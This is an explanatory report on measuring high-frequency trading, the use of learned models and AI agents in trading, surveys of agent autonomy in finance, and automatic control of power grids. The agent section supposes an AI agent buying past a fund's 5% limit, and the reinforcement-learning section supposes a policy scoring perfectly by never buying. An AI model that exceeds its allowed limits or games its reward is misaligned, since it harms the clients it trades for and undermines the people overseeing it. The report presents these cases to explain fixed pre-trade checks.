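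A better check comes from Paris, where the French regulator's labels identify HFT firms on the Euronext exchange up to 2017. A model trained on Paris data from 2009 predicted HFT about as well in 2017 as in 2010, so the signs of HFT in public data seem to have been fairly stable there. But because that model was trained on Paris labels, its success doesn't show that a model trained on Nasdaq trades correctly estimates the level of HFT in other stocks or in US trading away from exchanges.

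The model is also much better at telling stocks apart than at following one stock from day to day. In held-out data, it accounted for 82% of the total variation on Nasdaq, and the Paris version accounted for 72%. After lasting differences between stocks and market-wide movements were removed, the Paris predictions explained between 0.07% and 0.34% of the remaining variation. Ibikunle and colleagues attribute these low percentages to how much variation this removes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the percentages are already shares of what remains. Much of the remainder may be noise.

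The model's predictions could become less accurate over time for two reasons. First, every prediction is an average of labels from 2009, when HFT firms took liquidity in less than about 66% of volume on nearly all stock-days. If the true share for some stock had reached 80% by 2023, the model's prediction would have been too low. Second, the number of trades is one of the model's strongest signals, with more trades leading to a higher prediction. If pension funds' algorithms have since begun to split orders into smaller pieces, the number of trades would rise without any more HFT, and the predicted HFT share might rise with it.

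### Exactly priced orders in Shenzhen

*Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses data on every order sent to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange from July 2023 to October 2025. The data don't label high-frequency trading firms, so the researchers looked for orders that are hard to send without fast data.

Ordinary investors in China see prices in an app that refreshes every three to six seconds. In the first hour of trading, the best prices of a Shenzhen stock change about one to seven times a second on average. A firm that receives and processes every market data message can reconstruct the list of waiting orders and follow each change. Suppose the lowest-priced seller raises the asking price from 10.02 yuan to 10.03. A buyer whose app still shows the old price either offers 10.02 and has to wait or offers 10.05 to be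 safe, while a buyer with live data can offer exactly 10.03.

Guo and colleagues call this last order an active exact match because its price equals the best price on the opposite side at that instant. Their sample of 42.5 million limit orders (orders with a stated price) leaves out the smallest 30% of companies. About 30% of the orders in it were active exact matches.

These orders behave as if fast machines sent many of them. In the largest stocks, they typically arrived 0.02 seconds after the latest change in the best quotes, compared with 0.06 seconds for orders that matched neither best price. Half of the cancelled active exact matches lasted 3 seconds or less, compared with a median of 36 seconds for other cancelled orders. In the ten seconds after these orders, prices also tended to move in their favour, more so than after orders at even more aggressive prices.

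Guo and colleagues also used a natural experiment at the market's opening, when congestion delays the order data by different amounts for different groups of stocks. When one group's data became timely before another's, the share of active exact matches rose in the first group. This is good evidence that the measure responds to fast data.

Guo and colleagues warn against reading the 30% figure as HFT's share of orders. A slow investor who wants to buy immediately may submit an order at the right price because it hasn't changed yet, while a fast firm can have good reasons to send orders at other prices. The first error overstates HFT's share and the second understates it, and nobody can tell which is larger without labels showing which orders came from HFT firms.

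Even an exact count of HFT in Shenzhen wouldn't be directly comparable with US or European counts. Investors in mainland Chinese shares generally can't resell what they bought until the next trading day, which makes it hard for market makers to buy and sell continuously. HFT firms in Shenzhen therefore tend to take liquidity, and their share of orders may be low relative to their share of trades.

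### Figures from exchanges and trade groups

Exchanges know their customers and could in principle classify them well. According to WatersTechnology's *Predatory Algorithms On the Prowl*, the London Stock Exchange put HFT at 33% of its share trades in the first quarter of 2010, and 32% by value. The same article gives an estimate of 60% to 75% for the New York Stock Exchange, but that covers all automated trading, so the two figures do not show that HFT was twice as common in New York as in London.

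In a comment on rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed in 2022, MMI, a group of automated trading firms, stated that its members account for about 20% of daily US share volume. This figure covers only MMI's members, so it would change if a large firm joined or left the group, even if the market stayed the same.

Such figures also overlap. MEMX attributes 34% of US volume to wholesalers, the firms that fill small investors' orders. That volume is largely mixed trades, and nearly all of it would count as automated in a count of trades with at least one machine, but only about half in a count of sides. Adding MMI's 20% to the wholesalers' 34% may count the same trades twice, because a wholesaler can also be an MMI member. Adding a separate figure for retail trading could count some of them a third time.

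### Where "60 to 73%" came from

A common claim is that HFT makes up 60% to 73% of US share trading. The range most likely combines 2009 estimates from two consultancies, though it is unclear who first combined them.

The lower figure matches the one in the announcement of *New World Order* (Lee, 2009), a 39-page Aite Group report for clients. The announcement attributes "more than 60%" of average daily US share volume to HFT firms but gives no method.

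The upper figure, 73%, comes from a July 2009 commentary by Robert Iati of TABB Group, and newspapers picked it up within weeks. *High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, 2009) reported that HFT made up "as much as" 73% of daily volume, compared with 30% in 2005. By September TABB had lowered the estimate to 70%, according to its press release, *New TABB Group Research On US Equity High-Frequency Trading Examines Strategies, Sizing* (Mondo Visione, 2009). TABB acknowledged in the release that unclear definitions and a lack of evidence made the exact share debatable. It published 500 words on its method, but in a report for clients.

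WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cites a later TABB estimate of 51% of shares traded, down from 61% in 2009. According to the article, another newspaper printed 70% the next day. TABB revised its 2009 estimate repeatedly, giving 73%, 70% and 61%.

In *Demystifying and Evaluating High Frequency Equities Trading*, the rival consultancy Celent estimated the share at 42% for the last quarter of 2009 and forecast that it would reach 54% a year later. Its analysts made assumptions about how many hedge funds, trading firms and market makers would adopt strategies that depend on speed.

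Meanwhile, the figures were repeated without reliable attribution. Skinner (2010) complained on his blog that Wikipedia attributed the 73% to Aite, and preferred Reuters' figure of about 60%. Brattle (2011), an economic consultancy's newsletter, states that HFT firms accounted for "over 70 percent" of US exchange volume, and three sentences later gives TABB's estimate for 2010 as 56% of value.

An undated, anonymous web page, *algorithmic and high frequency trading*, presents the full range as current data from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers. The page also mentions an SEC report from April 2026 and calls Gary Gensler the SEC's chairman, although he left that post in January 2025. The page is not credible evidence that FINRA ever published the range.

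The consultancies' figures for 2009 may be compatible with the 29% of sides based on Nasdaq's labels. HFT firms may have been on at least one side of up to 58% of volume on an average stock-day, and weighting by volume would probably raise that figure. TABB also considered trading desks inside larger firms, which a list of specialist HFT firms might leave out. Even with these adjustments, the 2009 estimates would not measure today's market.

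### The main estimates compared

The percentages below use different units and definitions, so their order says nothing about which market is more automated.

| Estimate | Market | Date | Unit | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 70% | CME futures | Nov 2016 – Oct 2018 | sides, by volume | orders labelled automated | calculated from Haynes and Roberts |
| 55% / 73% / 90% | E-mini S&P 500 futures | Nov 2016 – Oct 2018 | volume with both sides automated / sides / volume with at least one side automated | orders labelled automated | Haynes and Roberts; 90% calculated |
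| 24% | 100 EU stocks | May 2013 | value | all trading by HFT firms | ESMA |
| 43% | 100 EU stocks | May 2013 | value | trading with short order lifetimes | ESMA |
| 29% | 120 US stocks, Nasdaq data | 2009 | sides, average stock-day | firms that Nasdaq's data identify as HFT | calculated from Ibikunle and colleagues |
| 26% | 8,314 US stocks | 2010–2023 | sides, average stock-day | model's prediction of HFT | calculated from Ibikunle and colleagues |
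| about 30% | Shenzhen stocks | Jul 2023 – Oct 2025 | sampled limit orders | active exact matches, not HFT's share | Guo and colleagues |
| 32% | London Stock Exchange | Jan – Mar 2010 | value | HFT, by the exchange's own count | WatersTechnology |
| about 20% | US shares | comment on 2022 proposals | daily volume | members of one trade group | MMI |
| more than 60% | US shares | Feb 2009 | average daily volume | HFT, method not public | Lee |
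| 73%, cut to 70% | US shares | Jul and Sep 2009 | volume | HFT, method for clients only | TABB, in Mondo Visione |
| 61%, then 51% | US shares | 2009 and a later year | shares traded | HFT, revised TABB estimates | TABB, in WatersTechnology |
| 42% | US shares | Oct – Dec 2009 | share volume | assumed use of high-speed strategies | Celent |
| 56% | US shares | 2010 | value | HFT, TABB estimate | TABB, in Brattle |

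## Machine learning and AI agents in trading

CME's label shows that an order was automated, but not whether the program behind it followed fixed rules, used machine learning or was an AI agent. The estimates of high-frequency trading don't separate these techniques either. A learned model may supply a forecast to an otherwise conventional program, or choose the orders itself. A language model may also research a company, decide to buy its shares and submit the order.

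### Forecasts for a rule-based program

The pension fund's VWAP algorithm needed a forecast of how many shares the market would trade in each period. A broker could average the past month's volumes, or use machine learning to predict each period's volume from the day of the week, the volume so far and the date of the company's next results. Either way, the algorithm uses the same formula to divide the order.

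A market maker can use a learned model in much the same way, only faster. The inputs might be recent trades, the orders waiting at each price and movements in related futures. The output is a single number, such as the expected change in the share price over the next ten seconds, and a fixed rule turns that number into quotes. In a simplified version, the midpoint between the program's buying and selling prices is

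$$c = m + f - kh$$

where *m* is the market's current midpoint, *f* is the forecast change, *h* is the number of shares the firm holds and *k* is how far the rule lowers the quotes for each share held. Suppose the market's midpoint is $20.01, the model forecasts a rise of 2 cents, the firm holds 1,000 shares, and the rule takes off 1 cent per 1,000 shares. The new midpoint is $20.02, so the program might offer to buy at $20.01 and sell at $20.03.

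A small model can produce such a forecast in well under a millisecond, so nobody can review it before the program uses it. Instead, people choose the training data, test each new version and limit what the program can do with the forecast. If a data error led the model to forecast a rise of 50 cents, a cap of 3 cents on *f* would keep the quotes close to the market. Staff can also compare past forecasts with the prices that followed, which makes it fairly easy to notice that a model has stopped working.

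### Learned policies that set orders

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to the highest total reward. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. A firm would normally train a trading policy in a simulated market, because mistakes in a real one cost money.

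For a policy that executes orders, the inputs might be the number of shares still to buy, the time left and the state of the market. The output is an order or a decision to wait. Suppose the policy has one minute to buy 1,000 shares. It can buy them now at $20.02, or bid $20.01 and hope that a seller arrives. If no seller does, it will have to pay $20.04 when the minute is up. If the probability of a seller arriving is *p*, the expected price from waiting is

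$$20.01p + 20.04(1-p) = 20.04 - 0.03p$$

Waiting is cheaper only if *p* is more than two thirds. Over many thousands of simulated attempts, the policy should learn to wait in conditions where sellers usually arrive and to buy at once in others, without being given this formula or the value of *p*.

A trained policy can react about as fast as a forecasting model, but it is harder to check because it needn't produce a forecast that staff could compare with later prices. Its behaviour also depends heavily on the reward. If the reward only penalises paying more than the starting price, the policy can get a perfect score by never buying anything, so the designers have to add a penalty for unbought shares.

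A policy can also learn mistakes from its simulator. If the simulator replays old prices that don't respond to the policy's own orders, the policy may learn to buy 100,000 shares at once, because doing so doesn't push up the simulated price. A firm can contain such mistakes by having a separate program enforce limits on price, order size and total purchases, like the hard blocks on other trading algorithms.

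### Language-model agents

Suppose a fund manager tells an AI agent to run a $10 million portfolio with no more than 5% in any one company. When a company publishes its results, the agent reads them, looks up analysts' forecasts, writes and runs a short program to value the shares, checks how many the fund already holds, and sends an order to a broker. It uses the manager's instructions and whatever it finds along the way, and produces notes and code as well as orders.

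The language model generates text at each step, so the whole sequence may take seconds or minutes. That is far too slow for updating a market maker's quotes but fast enough for a fund that trades once a day. The agent can also pass its order to an ordinary execution algorithm, which makes the fast decisions by its own rules.

Suppose the fund owns 20,000 of the company's shares at $20 each, and the agent tries to buy 10,000 more. The holding would rise from $400,000 to $600,000, above the $500,000 limit. The manager's written instruction may not prevent this, because language models sometimes misinterpret instructions or fail to follow them. A fixed program that checks every order before it leaves the firm would block the purchase.

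The manager could also insist on approving every order while letting the agent do its research alone. If the agent takes 40 steps and only the last is an order, the manager is in the loop only for the step that commits the fund's money. Approving all 40 would take much longer and probably add little. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) doubted that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action would be realistic.

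An AI agent can also contribute to trading without submitting orders. For example, a researcher might ask one to write the code for a better volume forecast, which an execution algorithm then uses. Most of the available evidence suggests that trading firms use agents in roughly this way.

### What trading firms use autonomous AI for

In the same speech, on 30 June 2026, Breeden said that trading firms "mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research". A week later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also listed coding support and surveillance, and contrasted these tasks with fully autonomous trading.

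Breeden's source was a review of practitioners' views on how firms use AI in markets, published by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. Practitioners should know what their own firms do, but their views are not a count of orders, and some firms may have reasons to keep a successful trading system secret. The word "mostly" also allows for exceptions.

Firms have good reasons to be cautious. The Bank of England points out that it is hard to predict an AI system's outputs reliably, and to validate and constrain a more autonomous system when market conditions can change quickly. An agent that does well in a test on five years of calm markets might behave unpredictably in a crisis.

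But the Bank also expects that firms may rely on AI more directly in trading and portfolio decisions if it starts to outperform traditional models in tests. This could happen quickly, because a firm whose agent already recommends trades could let it submit them just by giving it access to the order system.

As of November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, still considered the use of agentic AI in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This is little evidence of how widely small funds use agents, since those agents could trade every day without mattering much to the system. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown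 how hard they are to control.

The Bank is also studying how agents would trade if firms let them. In Project Logos, it is working with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, to observe language-model agents managing portfolios in a simulated market. The project may show how such agents behave, but not how many firms use them.

### Jonathan Hall's warnings in 2024 and 2026

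Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, gave speeches on AI and financial stability in May 2024 and November 2026. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discussed two ways in which firms that use AI models could put financial stability at risk. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he was concerned about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous systems that human traders may not fully understand. Such an agent could be a policy trained by reinforcement learning, without a language model.

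Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

In the 2026 speech, Hall described AI agents as a "new age of delegation", according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He argued that people have always delegated work to others whose aims may differ from their own, and that AI agents bring the same risk. A pension fund, for example, has to worry that the manager it hires will take large risks to earn a bonus. Hall called for governance, transparency and accountability but did not advocate new regulations.

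The dangers Hall described changed less than his explanation of them. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall warned of collusion and greater volatility, as he had in 2024, and also of a threat to liquidity provision. These warnings are about what autonomous trading systems could do, and they don't establish that such systems were trading on their own in either year or that their use had grown in between.

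### The claim that 52% of finance firms use AI agents

The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which draws on an industry survey. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), the university's own announcement of the report, describes the 52% as firms "already experimenting with agentic AI" and identifies software engineering as the industry's most mature use of AI.

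Far fewer firms, around 21%, had gone beyond the pilot stage, according to *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Burges Salmon. If all of those firms are among the 52%, about three in five of the 52% were still only experimenting. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% are probably mostly financial technology companies, whose specialised products can work with more autonomy on well-defined, repetitive tasks.

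The wording became stronger as the figure spread. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a news report on the June speech, states that 52% of finance firms are "already using" agentic AI. Breeden didn't mention the figure in the speech. The sentence after the figure reports her view that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, but a hurried reader could see the figure next to remarks on trading and conclude that half of finance firms let agents trade.

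The figure also counts firms and not trades, so even daily use at all 52% wouldn't show that any of them let agents trade.

### The 2026 survey of UK firms

In a more detailed survey, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, asked firms how much autonomy they give their agents. Legal 500 reports that the survey was published on 26 October 2026 and that 86% of the 196 respondents used AI. The figure was 75% in the regulators' previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Some of the increase may reflect changes in the participating firms and the questions, and the results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

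The findings on agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Business Quarter reported the percentages below, and the approximate numbers of firms are calculated from them.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
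| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The rows add up to 150%, so a firm can appear in more than one. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that 80% of firms have agents of some kind. Both descriptions can be right if nearly every firm with agents has at least one that only supports decisions.

These levels of autonomy don't show what the agents work on, since an agent with broad autonomy might only sort e-mails. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to carry out activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, even when planned uses were included. That is at most ten of the 105 firms. Because the count includes plans, the number whose agents were already trading could be much lower, or even zero.

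The proportion could be higher than 10% among firms that trade securities. If only 35 of the 105 respondents traded securities, and ten of those used agents to execute trades or planned to, the share would be 9.5% of all respondents but 29% of trading firms.

A count of firms also doesn't reflect their size. Lewis Silkin reports that the ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms considered highly material.

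CIO Dive reports that in another survey, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with 2% in the UK survey that had agents with broad autonomy. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys use the word "autonomy". If it includes agents that act within defined restrictions, the UK figure rises to at least 46%.

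### Small investors who use AI

Many small investors now consult AI before they trade. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) cites an FCA finding that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help with investing. That help could range from explaining what a share is to recommending one to buy. If the investor then types an order into a broker's app, the broker receives an ordinary order from a person, with no record that a chatbot suggested it.

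An agent could also place the order. According to The Paypers, the FCA has observed that agents can already manage payments and investments, though this doesn't show how often people use them that way. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' automated access to customers' accounts. Firms that allow this access will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. Without that information, a broker could easily mistake an agent's order for the customer's own.

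### Share of trading volume

None of these surveys or official statements gives the share of trading volume that comes from learned models or AI agents. That share would depend on which uses are counted. Suppose that 100 million shares change hands and that, for simplicity, only the buyers' orders matter. Programs with learned forecasts buy 50 million, learned policies buy 4 million, and language-model agents buy 1 million. Machine learning then plays a part in 55% of volume, but learned systems choose the orders for only 5%, including 1% chosen by AI agents.

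Labels like CME's can't be used to calculate any of these percentages, because all 55 million shares would be labeled automated, along with any bought by programs without machine learning. The proportion of trading labeled automated isn't an upper limit on AI's influence either, because an order that a trader types in by hand counts as manual even if the trader is following an agent's recommendation.

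## Automatic control of power stations and electricity grids

Power companies trade electricity with many of the same kinds of program that trade shares. Grids also need automatic control because the power going in has to match the power coming out at every moment, and a large mismatch can cause trouble within seconds. Grid companies therefore use layers of control. The fastest layers act before anyone could approve the action, while the slowest plan the next day's production and leave people hours to change it.

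### Why supply and demand must match

In most conventional power stations a turbine spins a generator, and all such generators on one grid turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. The grid's wires store almost no energy, so if customers use more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines. The machines slow down and the frequency falls. If the stations supply too much, the frequency rises. A big enough change can damage equipment or cause a blackout.

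Losing one power station lowers the frequency less in a larger grid. If 1,000 megawatts (MW) were lost, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, the frequency would settle roughly 0.05 Hz lower in North America's eastern grid but 0.15 Hz lower in the much smaller Texas grid. These figures come from *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, the organisation that oversees the reliability of North America's grids.

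The inertia of the spinning machines slows the fall in frequency only briefly. In one of NERC's examples, the frequency of the western grid reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after a large generator failed. In another, the eastern grid's frequency levelled off within 20 seconds. An operator who needs half a minute to read an alarm and telephone a power station would be too late to affect either event. People therefore have to set the equipment's response in advance.

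### Protection relays

A protection relay disconnects equipment within fractions of a second when it measures a dangerous condition. Suppose a power line normally carries up to 1,000 amperes and its relay has a limit of 2,000. When a tree touches the line, the current jumps to 8,000 amperes and the relay opens a high-voltage switch. More elaborate relays compare the current at both ends of the line or estimate how far away the fault is, but most still follow rules that engineers wrote. Engineers also decide which relay should act first, so that a fault on one line doesn't disconnect a whole district. Operators usually learn about the disconnection afterwards, then work out what went wrong and whether the line can safely return to service.

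Some relays protect the whole grid instead of one piece of equipment. They measure the frequency and cut off customers if it falls too far, because reducing demand also restores the balance between supply and demand. According to NERC, this takes from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. Some of these customers have agreed to it by contract, but as a last resort, relays disconnect customers who haven't. Grid companies choose these customers in advance, but nobody approves the disconnection when it happens.

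### Governors and inverter controls

A governor adjusts the steam, water or fuel that drives a turbine according to the grid's frequency, much as cruise control adjusts a car's engine. It works within milliseconds to seconds and needs no signal from a control centre. The size of its response depends on a setting called droop:

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P_{\max}}=\frac{\Delta f/f_0}{R}$$

Here Δ*P* is the extra output, *P*<sub>max</sub> the generator's full output, Δ*f* the fall in frequency, *f*<sub>0</sub> the normal frequency and *R* the droop. If the frequency of a 60 Hz grid falls by 0.1 Hz, the relative fall is 0.1/60, or 0.167%. Dividing by a typical droop of 5% gives 3.33% of full output, so a 600 MW generator adds 20 MW. The frequency would have to fall by 3 Hz for the generator to go from zero to full output.

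Most governors ignore frequency errors within a small range, called the deadband, so that they aren't constantly adjusting the turbine. NERC's *Primary Frequency Control* (2023), a non-binding guideline, recommends a deadband no wider than 0.036 Hz in the eastern and western grids. At that setting, the generator responds only to the last 0.064 Hz of the 0.1 Hz fall and adds about 13 MW instead of 20. Most generators in Texas have a limit of 0.017 Hz, which would give about 17 MW.

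Wind and solar farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their power to the grid's frequency. An inverter's software can follow the same droop rule as a governor. But most wind and solar farms already produce as much as the weather allows, so they can easily cut output when the frequency is high and can seldom raise it when the frequency is low. Batteries can do both if their owners keep them partly charged.

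NERC describes an event in Texas in which 759 MW of generation failed and the frequency settled 0.118 Hz lower. The grid made up the loss without any decision by an operator. Governors, the automatic controls that adjust generators' output when the frequency changes, supplied about 581 MW (77%). The other 178 MW (23%) came from lower demand, mainly because electric motors slow down with the frequency and use less power.

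A plant's own software can cancel the governor's response. For example, the governor may raise output to 520 MW when the plant controller's target is 500. Unless that target also changes with the frequency, the controller will bring output back to 500 while the grid still needs the extra 20. Nobody watches each response, so grid companies have to look for such faults in the records. Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3*, a draft standard for the Texas grid, requires a monthly calculation of how well each generating unit responded over the previous 12 months.

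### Automatic generation control

Governors stop the frequency from falling but don't bring it back to 60 Hz. That is the job of automatic generation control (AGC), which adjusts selected power stations every few seconds from a control centre. North America's eastern and western grids each consist of several areas, and each area's operator has to balance its own supply and demand, allowing for agreed imports and exports. The software measures how far the area is from that balance with a figure called the area control error:

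$$\mathrm{ACE}=(NI_A-NI_S)-10B(F_A-F_S)-I_{ME}$$

| Term | Meaning | Value in NERC's example |
|---|---|---|
| *NI<sub>A</sub>* | actual net flow out of the area (imports are negative) | −310 MW |
| *NI<sub>S</sub>* | scheduled net flow | −300 MW |
| *B* | frequency bias, the area's share of the duty to support frequency, always negative | −50 MW per 0.1 Hz |
| *F<sub>A</sub>* | actual frequency | 60.01 Hz |
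| *F<sub>S</sub>* | scheduled frequency | 60.00 Hz |
| *I<sub>ME</sub>* | correction for faulty meters | 0 |

The factor of 10 converts the bias to megawatts per hertz. The area in the example is importing 10 MW more than it agreed to. Since the frequency is slightly high, 5 MW of that helps the grid by absorbing surplus power, which leaves an error of −10 + 5 = −5 MW. The area should generate 5 MW more. (The western grid's formula has an extra term that corrects clocks which keep time by the grid's frequency. Texas and Quebec are each a single area, so their software only needs to control frequency.)

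The bias term also prevents AGC from working against the governors. Suppose a power station fails in a neighbouring area, the frequency falls by 0.02 Hz, and governors in this area add 10 MW, which flows to the neighbour. Without the bias term, the software would treat those 10 MW as an unplanned export and cut generation. With it, the error is 10 − 10 = 0, so the software leaves the extra generation running.

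AGC sends commands every two to six seconds, according to NERC's guideline. Restoring the frequency may still take 5 to 15 minutes, and sometimes longer, partly because power stations limit how quickly they change their output. Operators watch the error, buy or sell power, and phone power stations so that AGC keeps enough room to raise or lower output. If the stations under AGC can add only another 100 MW and demand is about to rise by 300 MW, operators have to bring in other plants. They are on the loop for AGC's individual commands and make the larger decisions themselves.

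### Economic dispatch

AGC makes small corrections around a planned output for each plant. Economic dispatch calculates that plan, about every five minutes in many electricity markets. The program looks for the cheapest combination of outputs that meets demand:

$$\min_{P_1,\dots,P_n}\sum_i C_i(P_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i P_i=D,\quad P_i^{\min}\le P_i\le P_i^{\max}$$

*P<sub>i</sub>* is the output of plant *i*, *C<sub>i</sub>* its cost at that output and *D* the demand. Real programs also limit the flow on power lines and how fast plants can change their output, and they require some capacity to stay in reserve.

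Suppose plant A can produce up to 400 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and plant B up to 300 MW at $50. If demand is 500 MW, the program runs A at its full 400 MW and B at 100 MW, for a total of $13,000 an hour. If the line from plant A can carry only 300 MW, B has to produce 200 MW, and the cost rises to $16,000 an hour.

This calculation is an optimisation that involves no learning, although the demand forecast it uses may come from a learned model. Plant owners decide what prices to offer. Grid engineers set the limits and can replace the calculated output, for example if a plant's staff report a leaking boiler. In five minutes, engineers can notice an odd result but cannot recalculate a grid with hundreds of plants by hand.

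### Scheduling plants a day ahead

Some plants take hours to start, so grid companies or plant owners have to decide by the day before which ones to run. Suppose a plant costs $10,000 to start and then produces 100 MW at $40 per MWh, while plants already running could supply the same power at $60. Starting the extra plant saves $2,000 an hour, so it pays off only if the grid needs it for more than five hours. An optimisation program makes thousands of such comparisons at once, while keeping each plant within its limits on minimum output and running time.

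The schedule depends heavily on forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, report that grid operators already use AI to predict changes in supply and demand. People have time to question both the forecast and the schedule. If a storm could bring down an important line, engineers may keep an expensive plant running near the city that the line serves, even though the program had scheduled the plant to be off.

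### Control inside power stations

A power station has many feedback loops of its own. When a coal plant gets an instruction to go from 400 to 450 MW, its control system opens the steam valves and increases the fuel, air and water together, while keeping temperatures and pressures within limits. The staff start and stop the plant, watch for faults and take over if a loop malfunctions. Some older plants have no automatic control of their output in megawatts, and the operator adjusts the governor's target by hand.

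Power station staff can't override every automatic action. When the grid's frequency is low, a gas turbine turns more slowly, so it draws in less air and its exhaust gets hotter. If the exhaust passes a set temperature, the protection system reduces the fuel, and output falls just when the grid needs more. The lower output can make the frequency fall further, repeating the cycle. According to NERC's guideline, the plant's operator cannot switch this protection off.

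A nuclear reactor has a shutdown system separate from its normal controls. Sensors measure quantities such as reactor power and coolant temperature and pressure. If these measurements cross fixed limits, the system inserts the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Designers commonly require at least two independent sensor channels to agree, so a single faulty sensor doesn't shut the reactor down. Operators can also trigger the shutdown themselves, and they decide when to restart.

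Wind and solar farms often have no staff on site. An operator in a remote control centre might limit a 100 MW wind farm to 60 MW because a nearby power line is at capacity. The farm's controller then divides that limit among the turbines and keeps adjusting the angle of their blades as the wind changes, without further instructions from the operator.

### Batteries and automated bidding in power markets

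A battery's owner makes money partly by charging when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive. For example, the trading program for a battery that returns 85% of the energy put into it might buy 20 MWh at €30 per MWh for the early afternoon and sell 17 MWh at €80 per MWh for the evening. The purchase costs €600 and the sale brings in €1,360, for a profit of €760 before other costs. If the forecast evening price then falls to €32 per MWh, the program can sell the afternoon power back to the market before delivery and leave the battery idle.

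Trading electricity by hand would be exhausting. A day of delivery contains 24 hourly, 48 half-hourly and 96 quarter-hourly periods, and on some European markets traders can buy and sell contracts for each of them until shortly before delivery. A change in the wind forecast can affect the prices of many of these contracts at once.

The EU's legal definition of algorithmic trading in energy is almost identical to the one for securities, so it covers a similarly broad range of software. *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024), a study by the Dutch energy regulator ACM, found that algorithms are widely used in short-term power trading and somewhat less often in short-term gas trading. In many cases the trader only monitors the program and can use a kill switch.

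ACM based these findings on 12 interviews and a survey that about 20% of recipients answered. The power traders who answered were larger on average than those who received the survey, and large firms may be more likely to use algorithms.

Exchange data come closer to measuring the share of power trading done by algorithms. On the continuous market run by EPEX SPOT, a European power exchange, companies can trade through a screen or through an API, which lets software send orders directly. According to S&P Global's *Power markets boost algorithmic trading amid changing sector dynamics* (2023), 83% of orders and 59% of volume on that market came through APIs in 2022. API users therefore sent more than three times as many orders per MWh traded as screen users.

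Helmut Spindler, who runs the trading platform PowerBot, told S&P Global that an order arriving through an API isn't necessarily automated, because a person may have entered it in another program. He estimated that algorithms could execute around half of the volume in Europe's continuous short-term markets. His company sells algorithmic trading software, but his estimate is lower than EPEX SPOT's API share, partly because he allowed for other exchanges with less automation. He said people still do most of the trading for delivery months or years ahead.

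The 59% covers only part of the exchange's business. EPEX SPOT's *Monthly Power Trading Results September 2025* (2025) lists 52.4 terawatt-hours for the day-ahead markets and 20.6 for the same-day markets. If 59% of all same-day volume came through APIs, that would be about 17% of the combined volume, not counting any API orders in the day-ahead auctions. In those auctions, an algorithm calculates the prices and winning orders from all bids, including those typed in by hand. An analyst could therefore call the auction fully automated or mostly manual, depending on whether they are looking at how the price is set or how the bids are prepared.

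### What engineers decide in Britain's control room

In Britain, the owners of power stations and batteries plan their own output, and the national system operator, NESO, pays some of them to change it. An owner can make an offer to produce more or a bid to produce less. NESO's engineers choose among these offers and bids, and this process has become more automated since 2023.

In 2023, Britain's electricity grid operator, then called National Grid ESO, was using a system called SORT in which engineers created each instruction manually, though another system could already create instructions in bulk. In December it launched the Open Balancing Platform, which can find the cheapest set of units to meet a target and send the instructions. Utility Week quotes the core program's developer as saying that an engineer asks for something like 100 MW in 15 minutes and the program returns the instructions.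 National Grid ESO's *GCDF* (2023), a presentation to the industry, gives a maximum of 300 instructions per run, sent at up to five a second, so the longest list would take at least a minute to send.

Accounts differ on how much the engineer still does after stating the target. Energy-Storage.news' *UK's National Grid ESO opens new platform* (2023) reported that engineers would choose from pre-selected lists of units. According to NESO's *Balancing Programme Events 2023 & 2024*, the platform creates the instructions and sends them automatically. The target itself may come from a program, since an older algorithm recommends each unit's output and the system adds up these recommendations for each zone.

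NESO has also described an option in which engineers select units from a list in order of price and the software only writes and sends the instructions. A count of automatically sent instructions would include those for units chosen by engineers as well as those for units chosen by software.

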